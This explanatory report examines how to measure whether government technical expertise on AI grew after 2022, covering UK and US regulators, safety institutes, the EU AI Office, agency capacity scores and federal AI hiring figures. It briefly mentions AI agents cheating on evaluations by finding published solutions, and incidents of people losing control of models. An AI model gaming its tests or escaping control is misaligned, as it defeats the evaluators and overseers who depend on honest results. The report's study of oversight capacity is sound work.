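# Measuring whether government technical expertise on AI grew after 2022

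## What governments knew about AI in 2022 and what they set up afterwards

Government technical expertise on artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of a public body's own staff to understand, test and judge AI systems without relying on the developer's claims about what those systems can do. Since 2022 the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and several other governments have hired AI researchers, opened institutes to test the most capable models, and written rules that depend on technical judgement. These steps may not have made governments more competent, and measuring whether they did requires a starting point. This is usually 2022, because OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November of that year and most of the new bodies were set up after it.

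### Frontier models and how people test them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. General-purpose models "can perform a wide variety of tasks", according to UKAuthority's *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute*. The same model may draft letters, write software and answer questions about viruses. Because the most capable models change over time, an official who learned to judge the best models of 2023 may not be able to judge those of 2026.

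A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or safeguards before its public release. Governments mostly want to know about dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and how well the safeguards resist attempts to get round them. A system card is the document a developer publishes at release to describe a model's tests, abilities and risks.

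Reading such results takes practice. To test whether a model can break into a company's network, an evaluator has to build a practice network, choose the tools the model may use, limit its time and attempts, and then decide whether success there would carry over to a real company. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluator gave it poor instructions and too few tries. It may also succeed by finding a published solution instead of working one out. "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", by researchers at the US government's testing center, discusses this last problem. It appears on the center's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department.) Anyone who reads a system card faces the same doubts with less information, since the developer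 made all those choices. An official who has never run such a test will struggle to judge how much a score shows about the model's ability.

### British regulators in 2022

According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, by 2022 the UK government had directed its existing regulators to take a light-touch approach and govern AI at the point of use. The government avoided regulating the technology itself. For example, a medical regulator deals with AI in medical devices and a financial regulator with AI in lending, so each needs people who understand AI.

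*Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) examined how ready those regulators were. The Office for AI, then the government's AI policy unit, commissioned it from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The researchers wanted a survey tool that could track the readiness of every UK regulator. They soon found that no single list of these regulators existed, as the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin recounts. They made their own, which included the Bank of England, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Farriers Registration Council, the body for people who shoe horses. They then piloted the tool and interviewed staff at large, medium and small regulators.

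Interviewees at regulators of every size described significant gaps. The Alan Turing Institute sorts these into gaps in the regulatory system as a whole, in single organisations and in individual staff. Interviewees raised the organisational gaps most often. Regulators lacked "absorptive capacity", the researchers' term for a base of knowledge about AI, the ability to work new knowledge into existing practice, and a settled way of sharing it internally. Regulators largely blamed a lack of strong senior leadership. They also reported difficulty attracting and keeping talented people, and one interviewee complained that people were "talking about the same thing but in different ways".

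One exception was the data unit of the Competition and Markets Authority, which had already developed machine-learning tools to spot possible breaches of consumer law on digital platforms. That took real technical skill, but a team can be very good at using AI for a regulator's own work without knowing how to test somebody else's general-purpose model.

The study is more useful for identifying obstacles than as a numerical baseline for later comparison. Its evidence is largely what staff said about their own organisations, and an official who has learned a good deal about AI since 2022 may well rate an unchanged team lower today. It also covers all kinds of AI, in the year before frontier models became a subject of policy.

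The regulators unanimously opposed a single AI regulator for the whole economy. They also disliked the idea of a coordinating unit inside central government, which might threaten their independence. Aitken and colleagues recommended a shared hub, hosted by an independent research body, to pool knowledge, training and technical staff. According to the AI Standards Hub, the research informed later government policy. Ministers later offered regulators £10 million for research and practical tools, but the AI Standards Hub thought meeting the regulators' needs would take more funding.

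Central government was hardly better placed. In the foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the minister wrote that "we were surprised by rapid and unexpected progress" in AI. Stronger evidence comes from a 2023 parliamentary answer, on the website Parallel Parliament, which gave the number of AI researchers in the whole department as 14, all in a team that had not existed before that summer. The figure excludes defence and the intelligence agencies, so it doesn't cover the whole state, but it suggests that the department responsible for AI policy had few or no AI researchers on its own staff in 2022.

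### American agencies in 2022

The American baseline comes from legal duties rather than interviews. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, published in December 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University examined a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI within federal agencies, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers split the three texts into 45 requirements and searched the public record for proof that the responsible agency had met each one. They found such proof for fewer than 40 percent of the requirements.

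Agencies with regulatory powers were supposed to publish plans setting out their authority over AI, but an agency-by-agency check found that 88 percent of those examined had not. Roughly half of the agencies had failed to publish an inventory of their own uses of AI.

Agencies may have done some tasks without publishing the results, so the true share may be higher than the under 40 percent that outsiders could confirm. Most of the tasks were also administrative. Publishing an inventory on time shows good organisation but is only weak evidence that anyone at the agency could evaluate an AI model. One duty in the Act does bear directly on expertise. Congress told the Office of Personnel Management, the federal human-resources agency, to identify the skills that AI posts require and to estimate how many federal employees held such posts, which suggests that Congress did not think it had a usable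 count.

The British and American figures can't be compared directly, because one study recorded how ready people felt and the other recorded which duties there was public evidence of officials carrying out. Both found a low starting level for AI in general, but neither tested whether officials could evaluate a frontier model. Civilian departments probably had almost none of that skill at the start, so later growth is easy to show but provides little evidence of whether it was enough.

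### The new bodies, 2023 to 2026

The first governments to act chose to gather information before they wrote rules. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* relates this choice to the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows enough to regulate a technology well while it is young, and by the time they do, it is hard to change. A public body that tests new models early is one way for governments to learn enough sooner.

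In June 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, launched the Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, to build a research team inside government. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023), says that Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute on 26 October. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* dates the launch to 2 November, during the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and describes the institute as the taskforce on a permanent footing.

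According to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), only the taskforce's safety research and evaluations moved to the institute. Its work on finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the UK's own AI capabilities stayed in the department. Ministers had also told the UK Parliament that the department had set up a central function to identify and monitor AI risks. Anyone who compares the taskforce of mid-2023 with the institute of 2024 is therefore comparing bodies with different jobs, and the institute's staff list leaves out officials elsewhere in the department who worked on AI risk.

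The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same week of November 2023 and placed it within NIST. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said its mission was to reduce the risks of models, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with it on safety evaluations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in early 2024 to implement the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The office's duties are much wider than testing, and include promoting the use of AI in Europe as well as policing it. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including one for AI safety, one for regulation and compliance, and others for robotics, health and innovation policy. The office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of independent experts.

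Both of the original institutes have since changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (UK AISI under both names). In a statement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the team had always prioritised threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the new name fitted this better (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He said questions of bias and free speech belonged elsewhere. Kyle also announced a new team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office.

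The American body has had three names. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The center continued testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it also became responsible for arguing against foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of a White House campaign to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes that campaign. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) still used the second name in late June 2026, and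 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the third on 12 October.

None of these renamings created a new body, so a tally of institutions from press releases would count the American one three times. But a new name may come with new tasks. CAISSI now assesses the systems of foreign adversaries as well as American ones, for example, so a rise in its published evaluations could reflect that wider remit as much as greater skill. The center is also less secure than its age suggests. The bill that Roll Call reported on would write it into law, which means that in mid-2026 it rested on executive decisions alone.

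Other countries set up bodies similar to the British and American institutes. Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024, within a public agency for information technology. Singapore gave the role to a research center at Nanyang Technological University later that year. Canada and South Korea launched institutes in November 2024, the Korean one inside a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. India announced an institute in January 2025 that works through a network of universities and other partners. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, dates from February 2025 and links existing universities and research organizations. All six do research, testing or coordination, and none is a regulator.

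### Who can test and who can compel

When the British institute was launched, the Center for AI Safety said that it "is not a regulator and will not make government policy". The same is true of its American counterpart, CAISI. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact for testing. Its tasks are to make voluntary agreements with developers, run evaluations, write guidelines and help with voluntary standards. None of these tasks gives it the power to demand a model, delay a release or impose a fine. A developer that declines to take part loses some goodwill and perhaps useful advice.

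The EU AI Office is the only one of the three bodies that both evaluates frontier models and can act on its findings. The AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, request information from their providers, require corrective measures and impose sanctions. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, fines for these providers can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission's enforcement powers start in August 2026.

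In Britain, the sector regulators that Aitken and colleagues studied still hold the legal powers over uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) found significant gaps in the country's "diffuse legal and regulatory network", and regulators' powers to force compliance varied. Four large regulators, covering competition, communications, data protection and finance, examine new kinds of AI together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but others have been slower to respond, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* observes.

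*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, compares the government's testing of AI with its testing of cars. The federal car-safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards. The government also has a testing center for AI, whose staff now answer informally to a White House office, according to the report. It has a voluntary pact too, under which President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", but the AI tests do not lead to federal standards for frontier AI.

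This limits what the testing institutes' record can prove. If UK AISI or CAISI became much better at judging models, then the British or American government gained expertise. But this would not show that regulators became more competent, because that depends on the staff of other bodies, such as the EU AI Office, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority.

A regulator may be able to borrow expertise it lacks, so one could object that this distinction is too sharp. The regulators interviewed in 2022 wanted a common pool of experts, and a testing institute could serve as one. But the institute's expertise counts only once it is shared, and sharing it requires someone at the regulator who knows what to ask and can understand the answer. This was the kind of organisational knowledge that regulators in 2022 most often said they lacked.

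## How to state the claim so that evidence could refute it

The claim "Government expertise on AI grew after 2022" is almost impossible to disprove. One new researcher anywhere in government makes it true, and a critic can always respond by naming an agency that still has none. A testable version would specify whose expertise it concerns, what task the expertise is for, when the comparison starts, whether the standard is absolute or relative, and what governments would have known without the new bodies.

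### Settling the terms

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not exist in 2022, so evidence could not refute a claim that its expertise has grown since then. A claim about the whole British government is refutable, because some of the institute's staff already worked elsewhere in government. For example, the institute lists Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as its interim director. His move added an expert to the science department but not to the government as a whole. It is usually best to count experts both in the body that has to do the task and across the whole government, because transfers cancel out in the second count.

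The task matters because skills do not carry over easily from one task to another. People who write rules need to know which properties of a model they can define and measure, and how a developer might evade a threshold. Testers need to build and run evaluations. Enforcers need to read a developer's documents, notice what is missing, and defend their findings against the company's own specialists. A government could improve a lot at testing and not at all at enforcement, so evidence about one should not be used as evidence about the other.

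Percentages are nearly useless here because the 2022 baseline was so close to zero. Going from one capable tester to ten is growth of 900 percent. It is better to give the number of experts in post at each date, which accounts for both arrivals and departures, and to say beforehand what number would be enough. The definition of an expert also has to stay fixed, because otherwise a department could raise its count by retitling its statisticians as AI specialists, without any gain in expertise.

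A government's AI expertise can grow in absolute terms while shrinking in relative terms. It may employ ten times as many AI researchers as in 2022 and still be less able to judge the newest models, because developers also hired more of them and the models became harder to test.

The last choice is whether to claim that the institutes caused the growth in expertise. The UK government's *Test and Learn*, a guide to trying out policies, defines causal inference as finding out whether an intervention caused an outcome, "rather than the outcome occurring due to other factors or by chance". In a summary of changes to its evaluation handbook, the Magenta Book, the UK government (2026) likewise expects an evaluation to establish "attribution and additionality", which here means how much of the new expertise the institutes produced and how much would have come anyway. Departments would probably have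 hired some AI staff in response to ChatGPT even without the institutes.

A researcher can estimate how much of the growth the institutes caused by looking at hiring before 2022, or at departments and countries that set up no institute. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the governments that acted first were probably already the most interested in AI, and a simple comparison would therefore overstate the institutes' effect. The evidence may strongly support the claim that expertise grew without settling whether the institutes caused the growth.

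A testable claim might be that on 1 December 2026 the science department, including UK AISI, employed at least 50 people who could design and run a cyberattack test of a frontier model without the developer's help, compared with fewer than five on 1 December 2022. These numbers are illustrative. A staff list could refute the claim, as could a trial in which those people were given a model and failed to produce a usable test.

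### What inputs, outputs and use can show

Input measures cover people, money and access. Output measures cover rules and test results, and use measures cover whether a decision took account of them. UK AISI's description of itself lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing, which are all inputs. As an output, DSIT, the science department, reported in its accounts for 2025 to 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute also says its work with AI companies enables it to support their safety decisions, which is a claim about use.

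Inputs such as staff numbers and budgets are the easiest evidence to find, and they are more useful for refuting a claim than for confirming it. A body with no technical staff has no technical expertise of its own, but one with a hundred may have hired the wrong people or given them other work. Budgets are even weaker evidence, because the body may spend the money on computing or outside contractors.

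Outputs, such as the number of models tested, are closer to skill because somebody had to do the work. But that number also depends on how many models companies released and how many they shared for testing. A simple count also gives equal weight to a test that can be done in an afternoon and one that takes two months. Finally, outputs show performance (what a body did) and may understate its capacity (what it could do). If a company withdrew its cooperation, UK AISI would test fewer models the next year with the same people.

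Whether officials use technical advice matters most to the public, but it is the least direct evidence of expertise. A minister may reject sound advice because following it would cost too much, or follow poor advice because it is convenient. To show that advice was used, a researcher needs dated advice and a later decision that officials would have made differently without it. The institute lists "informing policymakers" among its work, but this does not show that any policymaker acted on the information.

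These weaknesses are all problems of validity. A measure is valid if it tracks what it is supposed to measure. An agency can count its staff accurately and still have an invalid measure of their expertise. Political scientists have faced the same problem with American agencies generally, and have tried to solve it using both personnel records and surveys.

### Scoring agencies from personnel records

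*Bureaucratic Autonomy and the Policymaking Capacity of United States Agencies, 1998–2021* (Bednar, 2023) uses more than 190 million personnel records published by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The same employee appears again each year, so there are fewer employees than records.

Bednar first identified the staff who might help make policy. OPM describes every federal occupation in a handbook, and Bednar kept those whose descriptions mention developing, advising on or researching policy, along with those that involve scientific or technical research. Job categories are coarse, so the list includes chaplains and managers of hospital housekeeping as well as computer scientists and information technology managers.

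For each agency and year, Bednar then calculated five indicators for these employees:

- their number, on a logarithmic scale
- their share of the agency's whole workforce
- their average salary
- their average length of service
- the share of them with a college degree.

A statistical model combined the five indicators by treating an agency's capacity as a hidden quantity that affects them all. It estimates capacity from the indicators, much as an examiner infers a student's ability from answers to several questions. The expected value of each indicator is γ × (α + β × capacity), where α sets the indicator's starting level, β is how strongly it rises with capacity, and γ is how well it separates strong agencies from weak ones. The model is Bayesian and starts from a very wide range of possible values, which it narrows to those that fit the data. It produced 5,590 yearly scores for 261 agencies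 from 1998 to 2021, ranging from −2.38 to 3.59 with an average of zero.

Bednar required β and γ to be positive, so longer service can never lower an agency's measured expertise. This assumption rests on earlier research suggesting that policy staff keep gaining expertise over their careers. Bednar notes that it would need to be reconsidered for other tasks, such as law enforcement. Testing AI models is surely another such task, because a method learned in 2019 may be of little use on a model released in 2026.

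Multiplying β by γ gives the approximate weight of each indicator. The degree share, salary and the share of staff in policy jobs each have a weight of about 0.23, compared with about 0.007 for length of service and 0.004 for the number of staff. The scores therefore depend almost entirely on the first three indicators. This fits Bednar's finding that leaving out the number of staff barely changes the scores, with a correlation above 0.99 between the two versions.

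Bednar's ranking looks plausible, with the Securities and Exchange Commission at the top among the major agencies and the Department of Homeland Security at the bottom. Bednar also checked the scores by running sixteen versions of the model, with different indicators and different definitions of policy staff. The results were broadly similar, although the two least similar versions had a correlation of only 0.63.

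The scores agree less well with an annual government survey in which federal employees say whether their workforce has the knowledge and skills it needs. The correlation is 0.32, so each explains only about a tenth of the variation in the other. Bednar expected a modest correlation because the survey covers all staff, not just those in policy jobs. The survey is also a less independent check because Bednar used it to choose among the sixteen versions, though the versions differed little on it.

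For the most demanding check, Bednar measured how long agencies took to finish rules begun in the first terms of Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump, counting the days from the published proposal to the final submission for White House review. Each agency's score came from the autumn before the president took office, so the new administration could not have affected it. For significant rules, an agency scoring one standard deviation above the average was 12 percent more likely to finish an open rule at any given moment. Across all 5,375 rulemakings, including minor ones, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

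This is fair evidence that the scores capture something about making rules, but speed is a poor guide to technical quality. An agency could finish an AI rule quickly because its staff understood the subject, or because none of them knew enough to object.

### Asking the people who work with an agency

Richardson, Clinton and Lewis, in *Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill*, distrusted job categories as a measure of skill because skill varies so much within them. They also distrusted officials' ratings of their own workplaces, since few people want to call their colleagues unskilled. They used a 2014 survey of senior federal executives, which had a 24 percent response rate, and drew on the views of more than 1,500 of them. Executives rated the skill of particular agencies' workforces, including those of the agencies they worked with most, from 1 (not at all skilled) to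 5 (very skilled).

Some executives rate more harshly than others, so Richardson and colleagues used a model that adjusts for how each person uses the scale and gives more weight to people with direct experience of the agency. It produced skill estimates for 159 agencies, with the Federal Reserve and the National Institutes of Health near the top and the Transportation Security Administration near the bottom. The researchers present these estimates as measures of what well-placed people believe, and do not claim to have measured true skill.

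The questionnaire is a useful model for a survey on AI. In *2020 Survey on the Future of Government Service*, Lewis, McCarty and Richardson (2023) asked separate questions about an agency's skill and its overall performance. They also asked executives to rate the competence of contract employees and civil servants separately.

Personnel records and surveys can give different results. In Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, Christopher Walker discussed a study that used the 2014 and 2020 surveys to compare ordinary executive agencies with independent ones, such as the Federal Trade Commission, whose leaders have more protection from the president. Executives rated the staff of independent agencies as less skilled on average in 2014, but in 2020 there was no statistically significant difference. Using personnel records, Bednar found that independent commissions scored almost a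 standard deviation higher than other agencies. Both findings may be correct, because the records reflect degrees and pay among staff in policy jobs, while the survey reflects the reputation of the whole workforce. But a study of AI expertise that used only one method could easily report a result that the other would reverse. Walker also pointed out that a skilled workforce is only one sign of expert government, and that it would help to know whether facts and science drive an agency's decisions.

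The existing surveys would probably miss the AI institutes. Piper and Lewis (2022), in *Codebook for Agency Performance Data*, kept only agencies where at least 30 people could have responded and at least five did. The survey went to senior executives, and a new institute of a hundred people would probably have too few of them to qualify. A survey designed for AI could instead ask regulators, other departments and company safety teams to rate an institute on a named task, such as testing safeguards. The company staff would know the work best, but they would have an interest in how the institute was rated.

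### A young institute in the scores

A hypothetical American testing institute can show how measures built for ordinary agencies handle a new kind of body. Of its 100 employees, 80 are AI researchers. They all have degrees, earn an average of $160,000 in 2020 dollars, and have two years of federal service. Such pay is realistic for senior technical staff. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement for a *Workstream Lead* offered £125,000 to £135,000. The table compares the hypothetical institute with the averages in Bednar's data.

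| Indicator | Average agency | New institute | Standard deviations from average | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff in policy or research jobs | 50% | 80% | +1.3 | 0.23 |
| Average salary | $115,850 | $160,000 | +2.0 | 0.23 |
| Share with a degree | 74% | 100% | +1.6 | 0.23 |
| Number of policy or research staff | about 530 | 80 | −0.8 | 0.004 |
| Average length of service | 15.6 years | 2 years | −4.1 | 0.007 |

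Length of service lowers the score most, and most of that reduction is unwarranted, because researchers who spent six years testing models at a university or an AI company arrive with no federal service. Bednar acknowledged that the average "may penalize agencies that suddenly hire many policymaking employees". An alternative version uses total years of service, but that would hardly help an institute that is both small and new. Length of service has some value as an indicator, because people who know how government works are more likely to get a finding in front of the right official, but it is weak evidence of whether they can produce the finding.

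The institute's small staff also lowers its score, which is reasonable when measuring how many models it can test in a year but not how well it can test one.

The other three indicators raise the score for reasons only loosely related to AI. A degree in history counts as much as one in machine learning. The share of research staff is high mainly because the institute does only research. Salary may show that the institute can compete for talent, but only when compared with what its staff could earn elsewhere. Bednar tried to measure that gap by matching federal jobs to average pay in similar occupations, but the method failed for doctors because their category also included lower-paid health workers. It would probably fail for AI researchers too, because the average for a general category of computer scientists would not show what the leading AI companies pay.

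The institute would score about average with equal weights, because these pluses and minuses would almost cancel out, but far above average with Bednar's weights. Neither score depends on whether anyone at the institute can evaluate a model. If half the researchers left and were replaced by new graduates on the same pay, the score would hardly change, although the institute might have lost most of its expertise.

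A version for AI would need different indicators, such as years of work on machine learning inside or outside government and the number of evaluations each person has designed. Researchers could then check the AI version against a practical test, as Bednar checked the scores against rulemaking.

Bednar's published scores also end in 2021, before the baseline. OPM's *Data Downloads* provides individual records up to September 2026, with some fields removed, so anyone can recalculate most of the indicators for later years. But Bednar's data are mostly not broken down below the bureau level, so researchers at the American testing center would be averaged in with the rest of NIST, which employs many other scientists.

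### Whom to count

The definition of technical expertise covers a public body's own people, but many people who work on AI for governments are on loan, under contract or unpaid advisers. A sensible main count includes people whom the body employs and directs, and who can do the named task. Counting the loaned staff, contractors and advisers in separate columns records their help without overstating what the government could do alone.

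American agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and certain nonprofits for up to two years at a time, with extensions. Official data largely miss these secondees. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that the Energy Department had reported 53 people coming in this way between fiscal year 2016 and June 2019, while OPM's database showed one. Agencies did not have to report these loans, and the agencies GAO examined did not give secondees the formal performance evaluations that permanent employees receive. GAO recommended that OPM collect complete figures, but OPM refused, citing the burden on agencies.

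Secondees who work under the agency's direction add to its expertise while they are there. A separate column should list them as full-time equivalents, with each secondee's home employer and end date. Those whose home employer is an AI developer should not count as independent expertise.

Contractors should not count as staff. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) is the science department's July notice of a £5 million contract with the research organisation Rethink Priorities UK for research and evaluations for UK AISI. The money is an input and any resulting test is an output, but neither proves that civil servants could have done the work. But buying the work well takes some expertise. The department received 18 bids and gave quality 70 percent of the marks, so someone had to tell a good proposal for testing AI from a bad one. A useful check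 is whether the institute could repeat the test after the contract ended.

Advisory panels can inflate a count the most. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission announced the 60 members of the EU AI Office's Scientific Panel (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Counting all 60 as staff would make the office's expertise appear to jump that day. Most of them work in academia and serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). If each gave two days a month, together they would equal about six full-time posts.

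The panel is still valuable. Its members cannot work for or have a contract with a provider of general-purpose AI models, and they can issue formal "qualified alerts", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people lost control of models. The panel gives the AI Office access to advice, and the fairest measures of that are days worked, alerts issued and what the office did in response.

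Staff in secret agencies are government employees, but outsiders cannot count them. OPM's *Data Sources* lists the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency among the bodies missing from federal personnel data. Leaving these agencies out at both dates and calling the result a count of civilian expertise is better than guessing. Even then, someone who moves from a secret agency to a civilian institute will look like a new expert. The opposite error is also possible. Reuters reported in October 2026 that officials of the American testing center were to move to the White House. The data also omit the White House Office, so any officials who joined it would look like departures even though they still worked for the government.

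## What US federal hiring data show

The United States publishes more data on its civil servants than other governments do, so it is the best place to try counting AI experts across a whole government. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) releases monthly data on current staff, arrivals and departures. In principle, anyone can use these data to calculate how many experts are in post by taking the starting number, adding arrivals and subtracting departures. But federal personnel records have no single job code for AI work, so every published count relies on a substitute. The totals range from about 250 people to more than 10,000.

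### Who counts as an AI worker

The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OPM to estimate the number of federal AI posts, create or update a job code for AI work, and forecast how many AI staff each agency would need in two and five years, as OPM associate director Veronica Hinton explained in *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*. OPM declined to create a single code because it was "not conducive to individual agency needs and missions", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024). Its estimates and forecasts were late. The Defense Department had similar trouble. Auditors found that it could not say who should count as an AI worker or which positions required AI skills, FEDweek reported.

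The best available baseline is a National Science Foundation estimate that at least about 10,000 federal personnel worked with AI or machine learning or had skills in it (NSF, 2024). NSF produced the estimate for a report on whether to fund scholarships for future government AI staff. It combined three methods: using AI-related job codes as a rough proxy, estimating the share of workers in each civilian occupation for whom AI skills were a prominent part of the job, and buying totals drawn from online professional profiles. The data predate the hiring drive that began in October 2023.

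NSF's broad definition doesn't depend on job titles or degrees, so a weather scientist who uses machine learning to improve forecasts counts as much as someone who builds models. NSF also estimated that the wider pool of staff with skills in data, software and computing might be ten times larger.

Job codes are easy to apply and fairly stable from year to year, but they are too broad. The code for information technology management covers staff who run an office network as well as staff who deploy AI systems. Keywords in job advertisements reflect actual duties more closely, but they depend on how a personnel officer worded the notice.

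The Biden administration counted "AI and AI-enabling" roles, a category that includes data scientists and software engineers but also lawyers, program managers and recruiters. An AI team may need all of them, but a count of technical expertise should exclude people who could not test or judge an AI system themselves, so it is better to report AI specialists separately.

A count should also separate specialists who build AI tools for their own agency from those who oversee the companies that develop AI, because building tools gives little practice in overseeing companies.

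### The talent surge of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which launched a "National AI Talent Surge" across the government. *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (April 2024), the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's report to the president, contains the first detailed figures. By the end of March 2024, agencies had directly hired more than 150 people into AI and AI-enabling roles. Special recruitment programs had added 22, almost all of them Presidential Innovation Fellows, senior technologists who spend a year at an agency.

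The total had passed 200 by late July, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). In November, OPM (2024) reported that the surge had brought in more than 250 "AI Practitioners" in its first year. There seems to be no later official total.

*How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, cites a much larger figure of 750 hires by September 2025, which it correctly calls a projection. The figure is roughly the sum of three numbers in the task force's report: 172 people already hired, 72 whom the recruitment programs planned to hire by August 2024, and 500 whom agencies planned to hire by September 2025. The last official total was about a third of the projection.

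The task force's report gives 94 hires for the recruitment programs by the summer. This includes the 22 who had already arrived, so adding 94 to the 172 would count those 22 twice.

Agencies reported their own hires, and each probably defined "AI-enabling" a little differently. The definition matters because AI-enabling hires can outnumber AI specialists. Two of the recruitment programs, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the U.S. Digital Corps (a two-year fellowship for early-career technologists), expected to take on 86 AI and AI-enabling fellows in 2024, of whom only 35 were AI specialists. If the same share applied to all 250 surge hires, about 100 would be specialists, although the fellows may not be typical of the other hires.

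Leaving out the Defense Department changes the count even more. The department planned to hire more than 9,000 AI and AI-enabling staff by fiscal year 2025, twelve times the civilian projection. It had not settled who counted as an AI worker, so it is hard to know whom that figure covered. A civilian count is more reliable, but it should be labelled as civilian only.

OPM also reported that nearly 18,000 federal employees had attended its 14 AI training sessions, an average of almost 1,300 per session. Such training may help staff ask better questions, but attendance measures activity, so attendees should not be counted as experts on that basis.

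### Advertisements that ask for AI skills

Job advertisements cover a longer period than the surge and do not depend on agencies' own reports. For *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), Brookings collected more than 165,000 federal job notices from January 2016 to March 2026, in seven job codes likely to include AI staff. It used a language model to propose technical keywords, checked and edited the list by hand, and then filtered out routine IT and non-technical jobs with it. That left about 56,000 technical notices, of which just over 1,600 explicitly mentioned AI.

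The number of notices mentioning AI rose from none in 2016 to 184 in 2021 and 318 in 2024. The 318 were about 8 percent of that year's technical notices in this version of the analysis and about 9 percent in the version Brookings published three months earlier.

These figures show real growth in demand, but much of it came before the 2022 baseline. The rise from 2016 to 2021 was bigger than the rise from 2021 to 2024, so quoting "from zero to 318" as evidence of the response to ChatGPT wrongly includes several years of earlier hiring. The 73 percent increase since 2021 is still substantial.

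The wording of notices may also have changed. An agency that advertised for "predictive modelling" skills in 2016 might advertise for "AI" skills in 2024, for a job with the same duties. Agencies had a reason to use the AI label, because OPM had let them skip some of the usual steps when hiring for AI positions. A third of the notices that mentioned AI used a faster hiring route, compared with 17 percent of other technical notices. Counting only notices that mention AI can also miss relevant jobs, since Brookings found that some recent notices for jobs meant to speed up the use of AI did not mention it.

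Counts of federal AI job postings depend heavily on the method used. NSF counted on the order of 1,000 postings per year before the surge, three times the Brookings figure for 2024. Either series can show a trend, but combining early years from one with later years from the other would create a false jump or fall.

Job notices also don't show how many experts the government gained, since one notice may lead to several hires or to none, and notices don't record departures. Notices became scarce after 2024. Brookings counted only 160 for full-time roles explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and March 2026. That is fewer than in 2021 alone, although the restriction to full-time roles may explain part of the difference.

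### The departures of 2025

President Trump's second administration began cutting the federal workforce in January 2025, largely through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). People hired in the surge were easy to dismiss. Some were still in the probationary period for new federal employees, which can last up to three years and gives them less protection from dismissal. Others were on fixed-term contracts.

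Former officials told Bennett, for the TIME article *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, that most of the surge hires were soon gone from government. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped hire about 250 of them, estimated that about 10 percent, or roughly 25 people, were still there.

This estimate is uncertain because Quirarte resigned 23 days into the new administration and the article mentions no personnel records behind the figure. Other evidence suggests that more people stayed. In July 2026 the Digital Corps graduated its largest class so far (Robles, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*, 2026). The fellowship lasts two years, so most of these graduates probably started in the summer of 2024, when the program planned to take on 52 AI and AI-enabling fellows. If half of those 52 stayed, they alone would account for all 25.

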